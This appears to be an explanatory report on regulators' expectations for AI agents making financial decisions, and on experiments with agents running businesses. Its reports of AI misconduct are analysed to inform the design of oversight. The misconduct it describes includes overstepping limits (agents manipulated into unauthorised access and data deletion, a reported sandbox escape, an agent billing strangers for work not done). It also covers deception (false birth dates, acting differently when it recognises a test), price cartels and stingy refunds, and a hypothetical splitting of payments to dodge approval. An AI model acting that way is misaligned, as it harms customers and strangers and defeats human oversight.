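# Regulatory expectations for AI systems that make financial decisions without human approval

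## What is an AI financial decision made without human approval?

An autonomous financial decision is a commitment of money, credit or orders that takes effect without a person approving that particular act. It can be a share order sent to an exchange by a program, a payment, a loan approval or a bid for advertising space. Firms have automated such decisions for decades, but AI agents are newer and can work out for themselves which steps a task needs and then take them. Regulators in finance and advertising expect firms that use such systems to have someone who monitors them, caps their spending, can stop them, keeps records and answers for the results.

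### Agents, fixed rules and recommendations

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as payment or trading interfaces. The planning separates it from older automation. A standing order pays £600 to the same landlord on the first of each month, and whoever set it up knew every payment in advance. A classic trading algorithm has more latitude, and might split an order for 100,000 shares into small pieces and send one each time trading volume passes a threshold. But a programmer wrote that rule, and the algorithm does the same thing whenever it receives the same market data.

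FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, makes a similar distinction. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert writes for FINRA that agents can plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". That accurately describes how an agent chooses its steps, but it is a little misleading about deployment, since firms that let an agent act usually limit it with predefined rules.

A June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example of how an AI agent's planning can go wrong. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a financial institution pairs an agent for routine operations with a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. Because the model's output is probabilistic, the agent might repeat a task, do the steps in the wrong order or stray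 outside its assigned work. The institution keeps the agent away from all financial transactions until it has done more testing.

A model that only recommends leaves the decision to a person. One medium-sized bank in the FSB's draft built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small businesses. It extracts figures from financial documents and drafts the credit proposal, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted the figures with a little over 80% accuracy, which would be alarming if the bank lent on the basis of the proposal alone, but a credit approver reads the proposal and decides.

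Not every AI agent makes autonomous financial decisions, and a system does not have to be an agent to make them. An agent makes none if a person must approve each of its payments. A credit-scoring model that does no planning makes one whenever it accepts an applicant without an employee checking the decision.

### Four settings, and whose money is at risk

In trading, a fund's agent might read a company's results at seven in the morning, judge them worse than expected and sell 40,000 shares when the market opens. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* calls this kind of system a trade execution agent, which analyses market conditions, generates a strategy and carries out the transactions. In June, the FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, though institutions were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare the orders. The money belongs to clients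 if the firm runs a fund, and to the firm if it trades on its own account. People outside the firm and its clients can also lose money. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could drift into manipulating prices just by responding to each other's moves.

A payment agent usually spends a consumer's money. For example, a shopper might tell the agent to reorder printer ink when it runs low and to find the cheapest seller, and some weeks later the agent pays a shop the shopper has never heard of. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, expects such transactions to become much more common. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), AI will initiate transactions and execute decisions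 within agreed parameters, and one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them. A company can also have an agent use company money to pay supplier invoices.

Lending has the longest history of autonomous financial decisions. The FSB reports that several banks have built models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, often using "alternative data" such as payment behaviour and cash flow. Someone who applies for a card on their phone may get an answer within moments. The lender could lose money if the model accepts a bad borrower. A wrongful refusal shuts the applicant out of credit, while a wrongful approval can leave them with a debt they can't repay.

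Media buying means purchasing advertising space, now mostly through automated auctions. A shoe retailer might give an agent £50,000 for a month's campaign and let it bid for individual ad slots, moving the budget towards whichever adverts sell the most shoes. The retailer's money is at risk, or a client's if an advertising agency runs the agent. Consumers don't lose out if the agent overbids, but they may well do so if it places a misleading advert. Buying adverts for shoes lies outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not, so other authorities oversee it.

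### Mandates, hard limits and approval triggers

A mandate is the set of limits on purpose, amount, payees and duration within which an agent may act for someone. The ink buyer's mandate might allow it to buy cartridges for one printer from three named shops, spending at most £40 a month, until the end of the year.

A mandate that is just an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports the FSB's warning, from its final guidance in October, that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Other people can also manipulate an agent into ignoring its instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the same guidance in which agents being tested at a large life insurance company could be manipulated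 into trying to access systems without permission, and one tried to delete data files.

This is the reason for a hard limit, which software outside the agent enforces and the agent cannot override. For example, the card issuer's system could decline any charge from the agent that would take the month's total above £40, whatever the agent has concluded and even if someone has tricked it. In trading, the equivalent is a pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks or holds an order before it reaches the market. Hard limits are crude, though. The £40 limit would stop a £400 payment but let the agent spend £39 on the wrong cartridges.

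An approval trigger is a condition, such as a payment above a set value, under which the agent must stop and ask a person for approval. The shopper might require approval for any purchase over £25. For larger sums, the FSB's draft mentions dual authorisation, which requires two people to agree. Like the mandate, the trigger needs to be enforced from outside the agent, because an agent that misreads its budget can also misread the instruction to ask.

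### Forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft has a vocabulary for the ways in which people can stay involved, and most of the terms recur across jurisdictions.

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts alone while a person watches and steps in when needed, for example when the system reports low confidence in its own output.
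- Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect, without following single decisions. The FSB has highly autonomous systems in mind here, agents above all.
- Kill switch: a mechanism that halts or restricts an automated system, from cancelling its orders to shutting it down. The milder versions hand work back to people in stages.
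- Contestability: the person on the receiving end can appeal and obtain redress, as when a customer challenges a loan refusal.

A firm can combine these safeguards, and a serious deployment probably needs several. Only having a human in the loop prevents autonomous decisions altogether. A kill switch limits further autonomous decisions once someone notices a problem, and contestability lets people get a decision corrected after it has caused harm.

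It also matters which act the person approves. The FSB's draft describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's analysts approve every rule before it goes live, and the FSB classes this as human-in-the-loop. But the bank processes millions of payments a day, and presumably no analyst sees most of the ones that an approved rule flags, so what the rule does to a particular customer's payment may not have human approval.

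### Which documents bind a firm

Much of what regulators publish about AI is not law, and a firm needs to know which parts are.

Statutes, such as the EU's AI Act and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rank highest. A firm that breaches one risks fines or court action, and sometimes claims from the people it harmed. Binding rules, such as many of those in the FCA's Handbook, rank below statutes. Regulators write them under powers a legislature has given them. A regulator can fine a firm that breaks one, restrict its business or withdraw its authorisation, and a private person who lost money through a breach of certain FCA rules can sue.

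Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects. It is not law, but it shapes inspections and enforcement. A recent example is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work and testing schemes. A firm that departs from guidance does not automatically break the law, but it may have to explain itself to its supervisor. If something goes wrong, the guidance can also be used against the firm as evidence of what a careful firm would have done under a broadly worded rule. FINRA's notes on agents have even less force. A disclaimer states that they create no new requirements and that existing rules still apply to AI.

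The FSB calls its 12 international sound practices a menu. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, so it cannot fine a bank for ignoring the practices. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a client note on the June draft, the law firm Skadden still judged the practices likely to influence supervisors and, through them, firms. The FSB also states that local law applies regardless, so following the practices is no defence for breaking it.

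Industry standards bind firms through contracts and reputation. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, requires an outside audit for certification. A firm that fails the audit does not get the certificate and may lose business from customers who require it.

The same safeguard can have different legal force in different settings. Binding rules require EU trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, while the FSB only lists a kill switch among the common forms of oversight for AI agents in general.

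The bodies in the table below recur throughout the subject.

| Body | What it is | Force of what it issues |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Financial Stability Board, coordinating national authorities and standard setters worldwide | International sound practice |
| IOSCO | International Organization of Securities Commissions, the association of the world's securities regulators | International standards and toolkits, which members apply through their own rules |
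| FCA | Financial Conduct Authority, UK | Binding rules and supervisory guidance |
| ESMA | European Securities and Markets Authority, EU | Guidance, and drafts of technical rules that bind once the European Commission adopts them |
| MAS | Monetary Authority of Singapore, both central bank and financial regulator | Binding notices and non-binding guidelines |
| SEC | Securities and Exchange Commission, US | Binding rules and guidance |
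| FINRA | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, overseeing US brokers under the SEC | Rules that bind its member firms, and guidance |
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency | Enforcement of statutes against unfair or deceptive practices, some binding rules, guidance |
| ASA | Advertising Standards Authority, the UK advertising industry's self-regulator | Rulings under industry codes; it cannot fine, but can refer persistent offenders to public authorities |

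### How widely financial firms use agents

The most detailed official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

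The same share of firms, 80%, used agents to support human decisions, but far fewer let agents act. Agents that act within predefined rules were in use at 46% of firms, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, which amounts to an approval trigger. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could report more than one kind. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

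The 80% is probably too high for the sector as a whole. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the survey was voluntary, and firms with no AI to describe have little reason to fill in a long form about it. Survey results depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI of any kind, against 16% across the economy. Months earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of financial firms using AI at 75%. The equivalent figure for 2026 is 86%, though the two regulators warn against reading the rise too literally because the respondents and the scope changed.

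The 2%, however, is too low as a measure of autonomous financial decisions in general, because the question was only about agents. A bank whose scoring model accepts card applicants without human approval, or a trading firm that uses a conventional algorithm, could truthfully answer that it has no autonomous agents.

The evidence is thinner elsewhere. For the United States, Ruppert gives no count and reports only that brokerage firms are moving from discussing agents to early practical use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a university survey, found that four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry are back-office functions. The most common was process automation, which 79% of respondents had at least piloted.

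## Must a human approve each decision?

A human generally does not have to approve each decision. Under the guidance that applies across financial services, an AI agent may make low-risk decisions alone, but a person should approve those that could do serious harm. Each firm decides which decisions need approval, and its supervisor can ask it to justify the choice. Laws on payments, trading and consumer credit add further requirements.

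### Approval in the FSB's June draft

The FSB consulted on its draft from 10 June to 22 July 2026. The tenth of the draft's 12 practices says that firms should match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. Materiality here means roughly how much the use matters to the firm. A bank might therefore let an agent sort incoming invoices with little supervision but require human approval before the same agent pays one. The FSB phrased its advice on agents as a description of steps that financial institutions already take, rather than as instructions.

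For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the FSB listed human approval or dual authorisation above a value left for firms to set. It also listed restricting an agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

If a firm's only control is an approval trigger at £10,000, its agent can pay a £9,000 invoice alone. If the firm instead denies the agent access to the payment system, a person has to make every payment. The FSB did not explain which control suits which firm, but it also suggested limiting what agents can connect to until the firm is confident that they can do so safely. A firm could therefore keep a new agent away from the payment system at first, then let it make payments below a low threshold without approval once it has a record of working safely.

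In the draft, the FSB also suggested that firms prohibit some actions and require approval for others regardless of value, namely high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that a person originally gave the agent. If a firm sets up an agent to pay electricity bills, for example, the agent should stop for approval before paying a lawyer, even if the bill is only £50.

Human approval does little good if the approver doesn't review the decision. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An approver who sees only a supplier's name, an amount and an approve button can't judge the payment. A junior employee may spot a problem but lack the authority to stop the payment. An employee whose bonus depends on how many items they clear has an incentive to review them less carefully. The FSB's remedies include performance measures that reward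 the quality of review, and systems that show how confident the AI is in each output. It also suggested that different staff should design a system and monitor it after launch.

Under the draft, firms would also check for rubber-stamping by analysing approval patterns and investigating cases where people consistently accept an agent's recommendations unchanged. They would investigate overrides that suggest the agent is broadly misaligned. A 100% approval rate could mean either that the approver is not checking or that the agent's recommendations are good. Firms could distinguish the two by adding a few deliberately faulty payments to the queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons, though the FSB did not mention this method.

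The FSB suggested triggers that change the form of oversight when a system's performance changes. An agent that normally works with a human on the loop might go back to needing human approval for every payment if its error rate passed, say, 1%.

### Where a firm might draw the line

For example, a company whose agent pays supplier invoices might let it make payments of up to £5,000 to existing suppliers without approval, with staff checking a sample afterwards. One person would approve payments between £5,000 and £50,000, and two people would approve anything larger. Payments of any size to a new supplier, or to one whose bank details had changed, would need approval. The company would prohibit the agent from lending money, buying securities or changing its own limits, and would block those actions in software.

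The rule on bank details probably does more good than any of the limits on payment amounts. In a common type of invoice fraud, a criminal poses as a real supplier and asks the customer to send the next payment to a new account, and the amount looks normal.

Approval thresholds based on payment size also have a loophole. An agent that must stop for approval at £5,000 could settle a £19,600 invoice in four payments of £4,900. It could do this without bad intent, because if its goal is to pay suppliers on time and approvals take two days, splitting the invoice is quicker. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total paid to each supplier over a period such as a week, and software outside the agent has to track that total.

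None of these numbers comes from a regulator. A company with tight cash flow might need approval at £500, while £50,000 might be trivial for a large bank. The firm has to work out how much it could afford to lose before someone noticed, and record its reasoning.

### What changed in the final guidance

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status but, DIGIT reported, added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune attributed the tougher guidance on agents to responses to the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The story also reported that in July an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that worried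 policymakers.

A Taiwanese news report, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), gives more detail, drawing on a legal analysis by Skadden. The table compares the draft with the final guidance as these two reports describe it.

| Subject | June draft | Final guidance, October |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | At "appropriate checkpoints", and above a certain value for transactions | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
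| Higher-risk uses | Oversight suited to the risk | More intensive human oversight |
| An agent's permissions | "Least privilege": the minimum permissions and access for the task | "Least agency": the minimum permissions and access for the task |
| Identifying agents | An individual identifier for each agent | A unique identifier for each agent, so that systems can tell agents from human users |
| Agents compared with staff | Adapt human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Guideline removed; firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |

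The draft already had checkpoints, but a firm could satisfy it with a general policy that staff step in when something seems risky. The new wording calls for a clear trigger, which has to exist before the agent acts. A supervisor can then ask to see the trigger, pick 50 transactions that should have set it off, and count how many times the agent stopped.

The triggers also have to be "risk-based", so they could include factors other than the amount of money, such as a new payee, a customer in financial difficulty or a payment at three in the morning.

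It is harder to tell how much "least agency" adds. 葉 presents it as a new concept, but describes it in almost the same terms as the draft's "least privilege", which the FSB had placed in its section on cyber security. The name suggests a limit on how much an agent may decide, as well as on what it may access. An agent with read-only access to a client's account has few privileges, but it has considerable agency if staff carry out whatever trades it suggests.

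The removal of "synthetic employees" is the most interesting change. In June, the FSB had suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls as agents spread and treat the agents as a kind of staff. Employees have job descriptions, spending limits and a manager, and someone cancels their passes when they leave, all of which would be useful for agents.

The analogy fails because controls on employees also rely on the employees' common sense and fear of being fired. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to clear the backlog of overdue invoices by Friday. The clerk knows without being told not to pay the invoices that the company is disputing. An agent might pay them, because that clears the backlog. So a firm that gives an agent the same £10,000 limit as the employee it replaced is using a limit that depended on the employee's common sense. The firm would do better to base the limit on tests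 of the agent.

### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's approach resembles the FSB's, possibly because Ho Hern Shin, a senior MAS official, led the FSB's workstream on AI. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, eight days before the FSB's final guidance. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, confirms that this includes AI agents. Like the FSB's practices, the guidelines are not binding, but they probably have more practical influence within Singapore because MAS supervises the firms directly and the FSB does not.

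Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout an AI system's life, manage the risks of AI from third parties, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. None of these is a general requirement that a human approve each decision. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight and should also set the firm's risk appetite, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). For an agent that moves money, the risk appetite would presumably have to include roughly how much the agent may move before a person checks.

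Firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's capabilities.

Human oversight of a particular system seems to belong to the later stage. The earlier stage, due in 2027, has "oversight" in its name but concerns how the board and managers oversee AI risk across the firm. MLex (2025), summarising the draft guidelines of November 2025, listed human oversight among the life-cycle controls, along with data management and testing. If MAS kept that arrangement, a bank has until October 2028 to meet the expectations on how people supervise a given agent. A bank whose agent already makes payments would be unwise to wait that long, because its existing duties apply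 in the meantime.

MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful, so more specific expectations about approval may follow.

### The United States

FINRA addressed agents in its 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report, which it published in December 2025. It listed these risks:

- Autonomy: an agent acts without a person validating or approving what it does.
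- Scope and authority: an agent goes beyond what its user intended or authorised.
- Auditability: the agent's reasoning runs through many steps, which makes the outcome hard to trace or explain.
- Data sensitivity: an agent stores, discloses or misuses confidential information.
- Domain knowledge: a general-purpose agent lacks the expertise that a task in the securities industry needs.
- Rewards: a badly designed objective leads an agent to decisions that hurt investors or markets.

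FINRA added that the familiar problems of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts, apply to agents too.

Autonomy is on this list as a risk, not as a breach of the rules. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to have a human in the loop, which implies that not every step needs one. Ruppert returned to autonomy and scope in his January 2026 observations for FINRA, and the two are separate issues. Suppose a client authorises an agent to keep 60% of a portfolio in shares. If the agent sells some shares after a rally without asking anyone, it acts autonomously but within its scope. If it borrows money to buy more shares, it exceeds its scope. A firm could reasonably allow the sale without approval and block the loan.

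In *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise advised brokerage firms to have appropriate oversight mechanisms for AI agents and to make sure that their marketing does not overstate what their AI does. A broker that tells customers that a person reviews every trade has committed itself to that review, and may mislead them if nobody does it.

US banks have separate guidance on models, but it is of limited help with agents. In SR 11-7 (2011), the Federal Reserve defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It expected banks to validate their models and to have informed people independent of the developers challenge them. It did not expect anyone to approve each output. A credit-scoring model easily fits the definition, but an agent that chooses a supplier and pays it does not obviously produce an estimate.

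In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers conventional models, so if a bank's agent uses a credit-scoring model before approving a loan, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the agent. The bank still has a general duty to operate safely and soundly, but its own regulators have not issued a list of approval points comparable to the FSB's.

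### The dispute over approval

Supervisors, banks and technologists mostly agree that people should approve some of the actions AI agents take, but they disagree about who should choose those actions, how strict the requirement should be, and whether people can review them quickly enough.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS who now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network, said in November that banks and wealth managers must curb agents' autonomy over clients' money, and asked why an agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). A manager with 20 years of good results still can't put a client's entire savings into one company, and the agent has no such record. The FSB's point that agents do not reason like humans suggests that their limits should, if anything, be tighter than a manager's.

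But Menon's comparison supports setting limits on agents more than it supports approving each decision. Portfolio managers trade without asking anyone, as long as they stay within their mandates. If agents had the same boundaries, they would need approval only for decisions that would exceed them.

A better reason for fixed approval points is that they do not depend on the agent's confidence in its own decisions. A firm can have an agent refer decisions to a human when its confidence is low, but that fails when the agent is confident and wrong, or when someone has manipulated it, as happened in the life insurer's tests. An approval trigger at £10,000 works in both cases. Fixed approval points matter most for payments, which can be very hard to recover.

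People are not very good at approving things in bulk. An employee who receives 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks. If the firm responds to a mistake by lowering the threshold at which approval is required, the number of requests rises and the time for each falls. 葉 reports that the FSB's final guidance warns of "deskilling", in which staff who rely too much on AI lose their professional skills. An approver who no longer prepares payments may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. How many errors human checkers catch is a question for experiments, but the arithmetic alone suggests that a firm should ask for approval rarely and review each request carefully.

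The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, raised a different concern in its letter to the FSB of 21 July. It welcomed the draft but argued that nobody should turn the draft's practices and case studies into prescriptions (GFMA, 2026). For example, the FSB mentions dual authorisation as something that some firms do. A national supervisor could then ask an asset manager with four employees why it doesn't do the same, and the firm would have to explain why it differs from an example, even if its hard limit works well.

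The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, thought that supervisors may come to use the FSB's voluntary practices as a yardstick. Skadden already advises financial institutions to consider benchmarking their governance against them. According to 葉, the FSB's members include 71 regulators and central banks in 25 jurisdictions, so many supervisors might adopt the practices.

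The "synthetic employees" guideline is probably better evidence for GFMA's case than anything in its letter, because it lasted four months. A bank that took it as a prescription in June and moved its agents into the human resources system would have had to rethink in October.

Still, the FSB has done a fair amount to address the objection. It called the practices a menu and stated in the draft that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need only some of them. Industry reaction was also mixed. The Institute of International Finance, another association of financial firms, called the draft's account of benefits and risks "fair and balanced" in its *Response to Consultation*.

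Vague rules also cause problems for firms. A bank that sets its trigger at £10,000 in good faith cannot know in advance whether its supervisor will consider that reasonable. It may find out only after something goes wrong, when the figure will look high even if it was sensible. Examples at least let the bank see what others do. The sensible compromise is for supervisors to require that firms have a trigger and can justify it, without prescribing the amount. Reports of the final guidance suggest that the FSB did roughly this.

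Finally, some people think human approval is the wrong tool because agents act too fast for it. MAS has some sympathy with this view. In July it published a framework for checking agents' actions automatically before they take effect, because agents increasingly work at speeds "beyond practical human oversight", according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The FSB has warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as quoted in The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

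Some fraud systems monitor too many signals for people to review each one. 葉 reports that a system in the FSB's final guidance, an agentic one at a large international bank, monitors more than 80 million signals a day and accounts for 75% of the bank's rules against credit card fraud. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. If a person spent ten seconds on each signal, the bank would need about 28,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and it would catch the fraud too late. The IIF welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks, and fraud is a clear example.

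The FSB lets AI help with the supervision. In one version, which its draft calls "AI-in-the-loop", automated monitors raise alerts and people respond to them. 葉 reports that the final guidance keeps this form. The FSB accepted that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or performed by AI, but added that the institution and its people remain ultimately accountable even then.

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent if both run on the same underlying model, so a forged invoice that gets past one could well get past the other. Someone also has to decide what triggers an alert, and if the monitor raises 5,000 a day, the people reviewing them will still be rubber-stamping. Many checks don't need AI, since a hard limit or a list of approved payees also works at machine speed.

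The argument from speed also applies to fewer decisions than it first appears to. It is convincing for card fraud and trading, where a minute's delay can defeat the purpose, but most large payments are less urgent. A supplier who has waited 30 days for £200,000 can wait another hour while someone reads the invoice.

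## How well do AI agents and their human checkers handle money?

AI agents can now run a small simulated business at a profit, but in the newest test with real money they lost money on every business they started. Agents have also done things that no spending limit would have stopped, such as billing strangers for work the agents had not done. The main experiments on human checkers, which are older and mostly from outside finance, suggest that people let many of a machine's mistakes through.

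### Simulated businesses

The best-known test of whether an agent can manage money over a long period is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

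Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vending-Bench 2 in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Agents have improved quickly since *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the original version, in which every model had runs where it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*), so the best agent earns roughly a quarter of what a skilled person might.

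Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, and recognised that it was being tested. It recalled the paper describing the benchmark and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, though Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. This makes tests a less reliable basis for setting an agent's spending limit, because an agent that recognises a test may be more or less careful than it would be with real money.

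### Real money

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' newest experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which used real bank accounts. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 and a debit card for each one. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. The worst, which printed funeral programmes, lost $503.

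GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little, but it sold nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business because it spent so much on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which a spending limit would not prevent.

The test was very short. A person might well lose money in the first few days of running a shop too, and Andon Labs had no comparison group of people running similar businesses. The losses also don't include the cost of running the models.

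*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café run by an agent that Andon Labs built on Google's Gemini. The agent had a $21,000 budget and hired people to make the coffee. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending was normal for opening a café, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

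Gloves and napkins are cheap, so a trigger based on the price of each order could easily have missed them. A stock record outside the agent, which rejects orders for things the café already has, would probably have worked better.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) includes some human checking. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money. Anthropic reported that the model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts this stricter procedure among the most effective changes, but it changed several things at once, so how much the procedure contributed is unknown.

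The agent in the second phase had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make each purchase, but the agent still made promises. An employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper agent and its AI manager were ready to go ahead, with draft terms of 400 pounds for $260. US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the plan ended only because another employee happened to know about the ban.

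Anthropic's staff were unusually hostile customers who enjoyed tricking the agent, and the sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records just over $14,000 in sales from seven real vending machines in several companies' offices.

The starkest case of harm comes from *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), an experiment by the start-up Bottleneck Labs. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One of them, running the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, had sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once.

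The budgets capped what the agents could spend. The seven agents had $2,100 in total and spent about $360 of it on real-world transactions. But the experiment's false invoices came to $12,431, nearly six times the combined budget. A hard limit on outgoing payments therefore needs a second limit alongside it, on what an agent may charge, promise or sign.

### Bargains on other people's behalf

An agent can stay within its budget and still get its owner a bad deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents came close to the best possible outcome only when search worked ideally. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave a seller's speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to do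 this.

Human approval might not fix this. Someone who approves a £30 purchase sees the offer the agent chose, and may not know that a better one arrived ten seconds later.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained with each other for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. They listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. The owner would presumably have refused the purchase if asked, which is a decent argument for seeking approval.

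Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market and randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to represent each person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences matter because the median price was $12. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The participants did not notice that Haiku, the weaker agent, had cost them money, even though they had all their deals in front of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. These were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, and they might check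 a mortgage more carefully.

### Harm within the limits

In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Agents could report problems to management, but they only ever received an automatic reply.

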